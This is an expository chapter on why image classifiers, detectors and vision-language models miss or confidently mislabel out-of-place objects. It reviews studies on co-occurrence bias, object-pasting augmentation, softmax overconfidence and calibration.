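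## Whether larger models or different training pictures remove the failure

Many of the networks described so far are small or old by current standards, and vision researchers have often assumed that the failure would fade as networks and training sets grew. Gairola and colleagues tested this assumption in 2026 on five kinds of model, from detectors trained on COCO to a chat model that reads images. They also changed the training pictures to see whether the failure would go away, which tests its cause as well. If networks miss out-of-place objects because of what surrounded those objects in training, changing the surroundings should help.

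### Measuring how unusual a pair is

To compare usual with unusual company, the researchers needed a measure of how strongly two classes go together. A plain count of shared pictures wouldn't work, because people appear with almost everything and toasters with almost nothing. They used normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of training pictures that contain class i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both classes. The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two classes appear together to how often they would by chance. Dividing by −ln p(i, j) keeps the result between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together). The result is 0 when the classes appear together as often as they would by chance.

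Suppose toasters appear in 1% of pictures and microwaves in 2%. If they appeared independently, both would be in 0.02% of pictures. If they actually appear together in 0.2%, the NPMI is ln(10) / −ln(0.002) = 2.30 / 6.21 = 0.37. If they appear together in only 0.002%, the NPMI is −2.30 / 10.82 = −0.21.

For each class, Gairola and colleagues labelled roughly the top fifth of its possible companions as usual and the bottom fifth as unusual. A COCO test photograph of a toaster, for example, counted as usual if it showed at least one usual companion and no unusual one, and as unusual in the opposite case. They then removed some of the usual photographs, which left 465 usual and 389 unusual ones. The typicality gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two groups.

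| Model | Typicality gap on COCO photographs |
|---|---|
| Co-DINO, a detector trained on COCO, smaller network | 9.5 points |
| Co-DINO, larger network | 5.4 points |
| Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts labels as text | 6.3 points |
| DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, with a new last layer | 8.6 points |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions | 9.5 points |
| OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pictures with captions | 11.0 points |

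The models' scores are not all of the same kind, so it is safest to compare the two Co-DINO detectors with each other and CLIP with OpenCLIP. The larger Co-DINO had a narrower gap than the smaller one, and training it for three times as long left the gap at 5.6 points. OpenCLIP, which was trained on five times as many pictures as CLIP, had a wider gap than CLIP.

All of these models had a gap, but its size is uncertain because there are few unusual photographs. Of the 64 classes tested, 28 have fewer than three. The size also depends on the cutoff used to separate usual from unusual photographs. For another version of the smaller Co-DINO, the gap was 4.9 points when comparing the top and bottom tenths, 9.2 with fifths, and 3.9 with 30%. If unusual accompanying objects were the only cause, the tenths should have given the widest gap, because they contrast the most extreme cases.

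The same kind of detector showed a narrower gap in a larger test, which used about 4,000 pictures per group from Objects365, another photograph collection. The gap was 4.6 points when the researchers ranked pairs by how often they appear together in Objects365, and 2.4 points when they used how often the pairs appear together in COCO. Real photographs of unusual pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the pairing, such as the objects being smaller or farther away.

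### Generated scenes of objects that never met in training

Photographs can't be used to test how a model handles objects that nobody has photographed together, so Gairola and colleagues generated STRANGE-Bench, a collection of 5,523 scenes. For each scene, a program chose a target class and up to five companion objects, and a language model usually planned the layout and wrote a caption. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, drew the scene from the caption. Another network checked that every intended object was present, and further checks removed scenes with unwanted objects. Fewer than half of the generated scenes passed these checks.

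Because the generator produced each scene as a whole, the objects don't have the cut edges of the pasted elephant. The captions also specified uncluttered scenes with every object in full view, so models score far higher on these images than on COCO photographs.

The table gives three models' scores for objects shown with their usual companions, then with unusual ones. In the first row, the object is alone and only the background is ordinary or unusual. DINOv3 is used here as a classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of COCO's 80 classes, and the researchers trained the whole network on COCO. The table reports F1, which combines precision and recall, for DINOv3 and average precision for the detectors.

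| Companions | DINOv3 | Co-DINO, smaller network | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 / 92.0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 / 79.2 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 94.4 |
| 2 | 89.2 / 64.2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 93.3 / 89.7 |
| 3 | 88.3 / 54.0 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 92.4 / 88.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 90.9 / 87.2 |

An unusual background alone did not lower the DINOv3 classifier's score. Adding four objects that usually appear with the target object lowered the score by less than 3 points, while adding four unusual ones lowered it by 44. Clutter alone therefore can't explain the 44-point drop. The absence of the usual objects can't explain it either, because the classifier did well when the target was the only object in the picture.

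Two explanations remain, and these scores are consistent with both. The classifier may have learned, reasonably, to treat a giraffe as evidence against a toaster, but given that evidence too much weight. Or its features for giraffes and toasters may interfere with each other in ways it never had to correct during training.

In 466 further scenes, the researchers tried to combine only classes that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. They couldn't always do so for very common classes such as people, so 76 of the scenes combine a common class with the classes that appear with it least often. The DINOv3 classifier scored 62.6 on this set, the smaller Co-DINO 83.3 and Grounding DINO 92.4.

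Both DINOv3 and Co-DINO had trained on COCO, so training on those photographs doesn't necessarily make a network fail as badly as the classifier did. The detector may have done better because only it had to learn where each object was. However, their scores are hard to compare directly because F1 and average precision measure different things. The classifier's F1 counts a class as reported only if its confidence reaches 0.5, so when the classifier missed the toaster, it may have found some evidence of it but not enough to reach that threshold.

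Grounding DINO's score of 92.4 probably somewhat overstates its performance. The researchers used the same detector to check the scenes and discarded any in which it found an object that wasn't supposed to be there. This removed many of the pictures on which it would have made false detections. Even so, the detector rarely missed an object, even among others it was unlikely to have seen it with, which is a considerable improvement on the system that failed to detect the elephant.

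### People looking at the same scenes

Generated objects can be malformed, perhaps more often in strange scenes. To check this, Gairola and colleagues asked volunteers to list everything they could identify in 200 scenes. Half showed a single object against a natural background, and half combined objects from the never-paired set. The volunteers weren't told which object was the target.

| Who named the target | Object alone | Never-paired objects | Change |
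|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 |
| DINOv3, ordinary training | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 |
| DINOv3, trained with pasted objects | 100.0% | 96.0% | −4.0 |

The percentages for people are averages over only three volunteers, but the difference between 1 point and 31 points is too large for that to matter much. The scenes came from an earlier version of the collection, which had gone through fewer checks. The objects were easy to see. In a separate check of 330 scenes, volunteers judged scenes with usual and unusual combinations of objects to be about equally well drawn.

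The researchers argue that a drawing fault would have affected people and networks alike, but this doesn't quite follow, since networks can react to details that people don't notice. The last row of the table is better evidence against a drawing fault. The same kind of network found nearly all the targets after training on different pictures, so the scenes contained enough information for it to use.

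### More data and larger networks

Because the models in the survey differ in many ways at once, Gairola and colleagues used the generated scenes to compare models that differed mainly in training data or mainly in size.

| What increased | Models compared | Average typicality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | CLIP, then OpenCLIP | 10.8, then 14.7 |
| Training pictures | DINO, DINOv2, then DINOv3 | 19.3, 21.5, then 23.9 |
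| Network size | OpenCLIP, smallest to largest | 16.5 to 11.0 |
| Network size | DINOv3, smallest to largest | 28.1 to 19.8 |

The gap was wider in models trained on more pictures and narrower in larger networks. These figures are consistent with the doubts of Geirhos and colleagues that larger collections would solve the problem. But the training method also changed between the three DINO versions, so the pictures may not be the only cause. A gap can also widen without a model getting worse, if the model improves faster on usual scenes than on unusual ones.

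Larger models did much better in the hardest scenes. With features fixed and only a last layer trained on COCO, the smallest DINOv3 scored 19.0 on the never-paired objects and the largest scored 52.8. For OpenCLIP, the largest model added little further benefit, since the gap was already down to 11.4 in a smaller one.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested how well 18 CLIP-type models classify objects when the background changes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, including beaches, kitchens and living rooms. One standard CLIP model was 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the generated images than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

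Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the background explains the whole drop by checking what the wrong answers depended on. Their method groups the patches of a picture into regions with similar features, then hides one region at a time from the network and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. If the regions that support a wrong label lie mostly outside the object, they count the error as driven by the background.

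By this measure, the background caused 15.6% of the standard model's errors on the new settings, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The model was wrong on 47.8% of the new pictures, so the background caused errors on about 7.5% of them. If the 9.1% also holds for the original photographs of these 33 classes, the background caused errors on about 2% of those. Misleading backgrounds would then account for only 5 or 6 of the 24 points.

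Confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, was a much more common source of error. The generator may also have altered the objects when it redrew the pictures. But the method probably understates the background's role, because it tests whether the background supports the wrong label. Suppose a forest background normally helps a model tell a chimpanzee from a similar ape. If the chimpanzee appears in a kitchen instead, and the model mistakes its face for the other ape's without the forest to help, the method attributes the error to the object.

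Larger models made fewer errors overall, but not fewer errors caused by the background. Three models trained on the same 2 billion captioned pictures classified 59.7%, 60.2% and 61.6% of the test pictures correctly, from the smallest model to the largest. The background caused 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% of their errors, or about 7% of all test pictures for each model.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training pictures shapes reliance on the background as much as model size does. Their figures support this only weakly, since the background's share of errors ranged from 15.7% to just 17.1% among four networks of the same design trained on different collections. Object size mattered far more. When the researchers shrank the object, the background caused 28% to 51% of errors, depending on the model. Some of this increase is what sound inference would produce, because context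 should count for more when the object provides weaker evidence.

### Pasting objects into unusual company

Training programs often alter pictures at random, for example by flipping them or changing their colours, to give a network more varied examples. Some also paste in objects cut from other pictures. Developers introduced pasting to give detectors more examples, but it also puts objects next to things they rarely appear with.

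Gairola and colleagues took this further by choosing what to paste according to what was already there. If a is the class of the largest object in the picture, their program pastes an object of class j with a probability proportional to

exp(3.5 × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

For pairs that never appear together in training, A is 1. A companion with an NPMI of 0.2 has an A of 0.4 and a weight of exp(1.4) = 4.1, while one that never appears with the class has a weight of exp(3.5) = 33.1, so the program is about eight times as likely to paste the companion that never appears with the class.

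The table compares this with ordinary training and two kinds of ordinary pasting. For each model, it gives the score on never-paired objects, then the typicality gap on COCO photographs. The first Grounding DINO row is for the model as its developers released it.

| Training | DINOv3 | Co-DINO, smaller network | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6; gap 5.5 | 83.3; gap 9.2 | 92.4; gap 6.3 |
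| Pasting objects cut from photographs | 86.5; gap 3.7 | 87.5; gap 9.0 | 93.3; gap 6.2 |
| Pasting photographed and generated objects | 95.0; gap 4.1 | 90.4; gap 9.0 | 94.6; gap 5.6 |
| The same, favouring unusual company | 96.1; gap 3.9 | 92.1; gap 8.8 | 95.2; gap 6.0 |

Ordinary pasting gave most of the gain. For DINOv3, it raised the score on never-paired objects from 62.6 to 95.0. Favouring unusual combinations added only 1.1 points, though this gain held up across repeated training runs.

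The last two rows also have an advantage on the generated scenes, because the generated objects came from a smaller version of the image generator that drew the test scenes. For the last row, the training set also included 7,805 scenes made by the same process as the test scenes. Training may therefore have adapted DINOv3 to the generator's style as well as to unusual combinations of objects and scenes.

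One experiment tested part of this concern by using only 40 of the 80 classes in the added scenes. On test scenes made up entirely of the other 40, the last two versions of DINOv3 scored 95.3 and 95.9, so the result doesn't depend on having seen those classes in the added scenes. A shared style could still explain the result, because the same generator drew the scenes for both halves.

The second row avoids the problem, since every pasted object came from a photograph, and DINOv3 still gained 24 points. By contrast, another method that alters pictures with an image generator but adds no new objects left the score at 63.3. This is good evidence that much of the classifier's failure on the generated scenes was caused by which objects appeared together in its training pictures.

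Removing an object's usual companion from the training pictures didn't have the same effect. In about 36,000 training photographs that showed exactly two classes, the researchers erased one of the two and filled the gap with plausible scenery. The score on never-paired objects fell slightly, from 67.2 to 65.8, when it should have risen if the classifier's main fault had been relying on the usual companion. (The starting score differs from the one above because this comparison used a longer training run.) The classifier could already recognise objects on their own, and it evidently needed training pictures that showed objects in varied combinations.

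The researchers also trained only the last layer on pasted pictures, keeping DINOv3's features fixed, much as in last-layer retraining. The score on never-paired objects rose from 38.9 to 70.1. Reweighting the existing features therefore recovered a good part of the drop in score, but training the whole network on pasted pictures recovered much more.

The full method helped far less on real photographs. It narrowed DINOv3's gap on COCO from 5.5 points to 3.9, while the simplest kind of pasting narrowed it slightly more, to 3.7. On Objects365 photographs, with pairs ranked by how often they appear together in that dataset, the full method reduced the gap only from 7.9 points to 7.7. Co-DINO's gap on COCO hardly changed.

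Training on pictures with pasted objects nearly removed the failure in generated scenes, so it should have narrowed the gap on photographs more if unusual pairings of object and scene caused the whole gap. Part of that gap may come from difficulties that the generated scenes avoid, such as small or partly hidden objects. The training may also transfer poorly, because a pasted object in plain view is easier to learn to recognize than a toaster half hidden behind a bicycle. In either case, the near-perfect scores on generated scenes are a poor guide to how much pasting would help in a real living room.

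A narrower gap also isn't always an improvement. Combining four photographs into one training picture reduced Co-DINO's gap from 9.2 to 6.4 points, but only because its score fell more on usual photographs (7.1 points) than on unusual ones (4.3 points).

### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues had tried a more drastic change in 2020. They trained a classifier only on pictures whose backgrounds came from a random class, so the background no longer predicted the label. On test pictures of the same kind, this classifier was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs. When every test background came from one particular wrong class, it was 22.3 points more accurate. When shown only backgrounds, it got about 15% right, little better than guessing.

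This is strong evidence that the ordinary classifier's reliance on backgrounds came from its training pictures, not from the network itself. The accuracy of the classifier trained on different pictures also varied by at most 3.8 points across the five kinds of test picture that contained the object, so the background barely affected it.

The new classifier gained accuracy on random backgrounds but lost at least 11 points on ordinary photographs. The classifier trained on originals got 53.6% right on random backgrounds, and the new one got 17.3 points more, or about 71%. The new classifier's results differed by no more than 3.8 points, so it can't have exceeded about 75% on ordinary photographs, where the original classifier got 86.0%.

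Some of that loss occurs because the background no longer provides useful information about the object. A classifier trained on random backgrounds learns that an elephant is as likely in a living room as on the savannah, which is false for ordinary photographs. The rest may come from training only on cut-out objects with rough edges. Gairola and colleagues largely avoided the loss by adding objects to photographs and leaving the original scene in place. With this method, DINOv3's overall score on COCO photographs rose slightly, from 81.9 to 82.5.

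### Chat models that read images

Chat models have learned from far more varied pictures than COCO contains, and users can ask them directly whether an object is there. LLaVA-OneVision, the chat model in Gairola and colleagues' survey, had smaller gaps than the classifiers on the generated scenes, and its gap didn't grow as the researchers added companions.

Other chat models still had trouble with real photographs. In the ORIC study, whose examples include the train that GPT-5 missed in an office, Li and colleagues asked 18 vision language models 2,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO photographs. Half of the questions named an unexpected object that was present, and half named a plausible object that was absent. Scores are F1 averaged over the two kinds of question, so random guessing would give about 50. GPT-5 scored 78.61, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 79.55.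 GPT-5 answered "yes" for only 71% of the unexpected objects.

How the researchers chose those objects affects what the score means. In each photograph, they considered only objects covering less than the median area. They then gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether each smaller object would be expected among them. They built the questions from the objects GPT-5 judged unexpected.

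The unexpected objects are therefore also the smaller ones in their pictures. To separate the effect of size from that of unexpectedness, Li and colleagues compared the unexpected objects with objects of similar size in POPE, a standard set of questions about objects that mostly suit their scenes.

| Size of object | GPT-5 found, POPE | GPT-5 found, ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% |
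| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 found fewer of the unexpected objects at every size, which supports the researchers' view that context contributes to the misses. But each size band is wide, so the unexpected objects may be smaller than the POPE objects in the same band. They may also be better hidden. "Large" begins at an area of 96 by 96 pixels, about 3% of a 640-by-480 picture, so a "large" object can be far less prominent than the elephant.

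Using GPT-5 to choose the questions also makes the results harder to interpret. It selected objects that it predicted were unlikely in each scene, and these may differ from the objects that are actually rare in photographs. If GPT-5 relies on the same predictions when it answers questions about a picture, the questions are harder for it than for other models. Its ranking just below Qwen3-VL-8B therefore doesn't show that it is worse at recognising out-of-place objects.

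Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a later version of the detector in the typicality survey, made the opposite kind of mistake on the same questions. It found 91.7% of the objects that were present but correctly rejected only 55.1% of those that were absent. It counted an object as present if its confidence was at least 0.25. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false reports and more misses, so some of the difference between models on this test comes from how readily they answer "yes".

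Training on questions of this kind helped, but mostly with absent objects. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 such questions, made from other photographs, and rewarded it for correct answers. Its score rose from 79.55 to 82.79. It correctly rejected 89.8% of absent objects, such as a ball missing from a baseball field, up from 84.7% before training. It found 75.9% of present objects, such as a train in an office, up only slightly from 74.6%.

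*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of oddities with a collection called ContraSense. Its generated pictures include a boat in a bathroom, a black banana and a burning ice cube. Five people checked the pictures and questions and discarded those that didn't match.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Strange pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% |
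| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 81.7% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0% | 35.9% |

People scored 96.0% on the strange pictures, while the best model scored about 60%. Companies have since replaced the tested models with stronger ones, so the 60% score does not measure what current models can do.

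The scoring is also strict, because a model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six multiple-choice questions about it correctly. The questions cover details such as the objects' class, colour, number and position. If errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time would score 0.92⁶, or about 61%. GPT-4.1 could therefore score 60% while recognising the great majority of the objects.

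The comparison with ordinary pictures exaggerates the effect of strangeness, because one of the six questions is different. It asks what is odd about the scene in strange pictures, but asks about an object's function in ordinary ones. The models answered the function question correctly more than 95% of the time on average even when Lin and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise, so it doesn't measure how well they see.

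Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier oddities. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on them, compared with 45.5% on objects in an impossible state or use, such as the burning ice cube. Lin and colleagues suggest that a clash between an object and its scene is easy to notice because the model has learned what usually goes together. If so, the associations that can make a model miss an elephant may also help it recognise that something is out of place.

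Errors on ordinary scenes have nearly disappeared. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared how nine models from 2017 to 2025, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, described 200 pictures. Half of the pictures came from COCO, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. When a chat model's description left out an important object, the researchers asked it follow-up questions to find out whether it had missed the object, misnamed it or simply not mentioned it.

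The older systems often missed or misnamed important objects, while the chat models almost never did. This is a large improvement in recognition, but Murlidaran and Eckstein didn't choose their pictures for out-of-place objects. In an ordinary kitchen or street, context usually suggests the right answer, so a model that relied on it too heavily would also do well.

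## Why the wrong answer comes with high confidence

Networks often assign high confidence to wrong labels on unfamiliar pictures, so someone who checks only low-confidence labels could miss a mislabeled elephant. This happens with objects the network has never seen because confidence only compares the listed labels with one another. When an object is out of place, its surroundings can also provide strong evidence for the wrong label.

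### An elephant scored as a chair

Suppose the classifier from the popular story, trained only on living rooms, has the labels "chair", "sofa" and "television". An elephant produces scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so softmax gives "chair" a confidence of 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%.

No step in this calculation compares the elephant with the training pictures. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −96, −99 and −100 would also give "chair" 94%. High confidence means one label fits much better than the others on the list, but that label may still fit badly.

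If all three scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the confidence in "chair" rises to 99.7%. The order of the labels stays the same, but the lead of "chair" over "sofa" grows from 3 to 6. This raises the ratio of their confidences from about 20 to about 400. An unfamiliar object that produces strong responses can therefore get a more confident label than an ordinary chair.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1 as inputs move farther from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

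Now take a picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the scaled picture eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of class i over class j is

sᵢ − sⱼ = α × (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (aᵢ − aⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for class i in that region, aᵢ is the constant for that class, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The top class's lead grows in proportion to α, so the confidence in that class approaches 1. The result holds for almost every starting picture, provided no two classes have identical weights in the region.

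Dividing all the scores by a fixed number doesn't prevent this, since a larger α undoes the division. Some other designs avoid the problem. In radial basis function networks, units respond only to inputs close to stored examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that these networks' confidences become nearly equal across classes far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that dominates the original ones far from the training data.

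Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. They tested the idea by scaling up random noise. One of their networks was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its confidence reached 99.9% when the noise was scaled up by a median factor of 8.1, by which point most of the inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers brought the pixel values back into the allowed range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. So extreme confidence on meaningless images also occurs within the range of valid pixel values, where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

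An elephant in a living room isn't far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Its pixel values lie in the normal range, and many of them belong to an ordinary room, so only the combination is unusual. The theorem is a good reason not to treat confidence as a general measure of familiarity, but it doesn't predict the confidence for a particular picture of an elephant. That confidence depends on which features the elephant activates and which labels those features support.

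### Familiar surroundings and a confident mistake

A network that has learned "elephant" from outdoor photographs can also be confidently wrong because the background supports another label more strongly. Suppose the trunk and hide add 4 to the score for "elephant", while the carpet, curtains and lamp add 7 to the score for "chair". If we ignore the other labels, the lead of 3 gives "chair" a confidence of 95%. Carpets and curtains reliably predicted furniture in training, so they have large weights, and the final layer applies those weights in full even when there is an elephant on the carpet. The cow classifier in the earlier example labelled a cow on sand "camel" with 88% confidence for the same reason.

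You also can't tell from the confidence that the evidence conflicts. A picture with no animal and only modest signs of a chair, with scores of 3 for "chair" and 0 for "elephant", gets the same 95% as the picture with the elephant. In the elephant picture, the classifier has the right label available and every feature may look much as it did in training, but the familiar room makes it confident in the wrong label.

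Not all mistakes of this kind come with high confidence. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule for swapping two labels with close scores, and it corrected about 40% of the found-but-lost errors in their study. In at least those cases, the wrong label had only a narrow lead.

### Confidence from a tenth of the pixels

A network can give a confident answer when almost none of the object is visible, as Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly hid the pixels that seemed to matter least to the network's confidence in its label, leaving a small set that still kept the confidence above a chosen level. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, 9% of the pixels were enough on average for 90% confidence.

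Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the remaining pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is often near the centre. For a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and the table behind it; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes the classifier as "using primarily image borders". The word "primarily" matters because the program could choose pixels anywhere in each picture, not just in a frame along its edge.

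To test whether the networks were just overconfident about meaningless fragments, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. A new Inception v3 trained on 10% of each photograph's pixels labelled 71.4% of the test photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for the network trained on whole photographs. The selected pixels therefore contained patterns that also predicted the labels of new pictures.

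Three networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 photographs were almost as accurate when shown only a selected 5% of the pixels, and their average confidence was 1 to 4 percentage points higher. Four people who tried to name the objects from such fragments were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The fragments are less independent of the object than they look. The program chose the pixels using a network that processed the whole picture, so their arrangement may reveal that network's answer. The fragments were also tailored to one network. One network was 94.8% accurate on its own fragments, but a second network of the same design, trained separately on whole photographs, was only 25.8% accurate on them.

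The experiment shows that a network can be 90% confident without having found the object. It doesn't show that borders usually decide the label, because a fully visible elephant might outweigh a set of pixels that is sufficient on its own. Wrong answers required fewer pixels than right ones to reach the same confidence, even though the network was less confident on whole pictures when it was wrong.

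### Why a detector can report nothing

A detector has a "background" class, which the three-label classifier lacks. Suppose the detector gives a box around the elephant the same scores of 4, 1 and 0, and gives "background" a score of 5. The exponential of 5 is 148.4, so "background" gets 72% and "chair" drops from 94% to 26%. If the detector reports only objects with a confidence of at least 50%, it reports no object in that box.

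Unlabelled objects in the training photographs make a detector more likely to miss objects it hasn't learned to label. It can also miss an out-of-place elephant, even though it has learned that label, if the room lowers the "elephant" score below the threshold.

Detectors differ in how they allow for "no object". *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) compares the main designs. Faster R-CNN has a background class, as in the example. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so all its confidences can be low at once. YOLO detectors first estimate "objectness", which their developers describe as the probability that a box contains one of the known objects.

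None of these designs reliably rejects unknown objects. In theory, a yes-or-no prediction can be confidently positive for an unlimited range of inputs unlike any in training. YOLO's objectness score is also high for many objects outside the list, so Dhamija and colleagues argue that it measures whether a box contains any kind of object.

The background class often gets a higher probability than the correct label even when the box contains a known object, so detectors generally report any object class that passes the threshold, whether or not background scores higher.

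### Detectors that had never learned "elephant"

Dhamija and colleagues came closer to the popular story than the 2018 experiment did, because they tested detectors on elephants after training them on PASCAL VOC, whose 20 classes don't include elephants. In their opening examples, which contain elephants and other unlisted objects, Faster R-CNN produced a cow label with 0.96 confidence and a horse label with 0.93, while RetinaNet produced a cow label with 0.77. The elephants were among grass and trees, a setting where cows and horses are common. The examples can't show whether the animal or its surroundings contributed more to the labels.

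They also give an example of a known object that a detector misnamed because snow or rain had changed its appearance. The detector gave the label "bottle" twice, with confidences of 0.76 and 0.95. Like the elephant in the living room, this was an object the detector had been trained to recognize, shown in unusual conditions, but here the conditions had altered the object itself.

Other detectors often gave no answer. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined a standard test for unknown objects that uses photographs from COCO and OpenImages. A Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC drew no box in 36% of the COCO pictures and 27% of the OpenImages ones. For one trained on driving scenes, the figures were 45% and 59%. Those pictures did not affect the test's usual scores, which evaluate only the boxes a detector draws. A detector can therefore miss an unknown object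 without lowering its score, but labelling the object "cow" counts as an error.

### A zebra described as a giraffe

Chat models that read images can answer in any words, so a short list of labels doesn't force them into a mistake. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested what such a model does with an object missing from part of its training.

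The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which joins a vision network to a language model. An adapter between the two learns to pass visual information to the language model by training on pictures paired with text. The researchers removed 15 concepts from these pairs, five at a time. The concepts included zebras, pizzas, umbrellas and violins. They discarded a pair if its text named one of the concepts being removed or if another network classified its picture as probably showing one. The vision network had already learned to classify all 15 concepts, and the language model could still answer questions about them.

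The researchers then showed the models about 100 photographs of each concept and asked what was in them.

| Model | Named the object after training without it | Named the object after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

In the examples, LLaVA described an umbrella as a colourful kite and a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". It had evidently detected the zebra's stripes but connected them with the wrong animal. The descriptions are fluent and don't express doubt, but the researchers counted only how often the model named the object. They did not measure its confidence, so the study can't show how confident the model was in its mistakes.

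This failure is midway between the two elephant cases. Zebras were absent from the paired training data, but the vision network and the language model had each learned about them separately. As with the out-of-place elephant, the wrong answer doesn't mean the network lacked features for the object.

Even 21.5% may overstate what the larger model could do without paired examples. In an early version, the filter missed about 20 pairs containing the spelling "tooth brush", so the model recognised toothbrushes much more often. Filtering the pictures more strictly roughly halved the larger model's success rate. When asked for only the main object, LLaVA had a similar success rate of 19.6%, so it wasn't succeeding just by listing things likely to be in the scene.

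Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between how vision and language models represent the world, and they expect these differences to persist in larger models. Their experiment is good evidence that knowledge in one doesn't automatically transfer to the other. It is weaker evidence for their prediction about larger models, because the larger model did better and they couldn't rule out that some of its training pairs still contained the concepts that were supposed to be missing.

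### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

A network is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on which pictures it is tested on. The usual training loss encourages calibration on the training distribution, because the average loss there is lowest when the confidences equal the true frequencies. But the loss doesn't constrain confidences for pictures that this distribution never produces. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 ordinary pictures "chair" with a confidence of 0.94, and 940 of them show chairs. If it gives the same scores to 1,000 pictures of elephants, its confidence is still 0.94, but every answer is wrong.

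Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test pictures, and 91.1% of its answers were correct. These averages are close, but that alone doesn't prove the network was calibrated at every level of confidence. On photographs of classrooms, its average confidence was still 73.8%, although none of its ten animal and vehicle labels describes a classroom.

The researchers also trained a version of the network to give low confidence on random noise and on noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence of both versions. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 10%.

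| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The new training removed the excess confidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but barely changed it on the classrooms or the ImageNet photographs. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce on pictures whose structure resembles that of the training pictures. A photograph of an elephant in a living room is one of these harder cases because it is ordinary in most respects.

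Developers often improve calibration by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature, which they choose using familiar pictures. A temperature of 2 turns the elephant's scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the confidence in "chair" from 94% to 74%. But the confidence for a real chair with the same original scores also drops to 74%. The correction can therefore fix the average confidence on familiar pictures while still giving the elephant and the real chair the same confidence.

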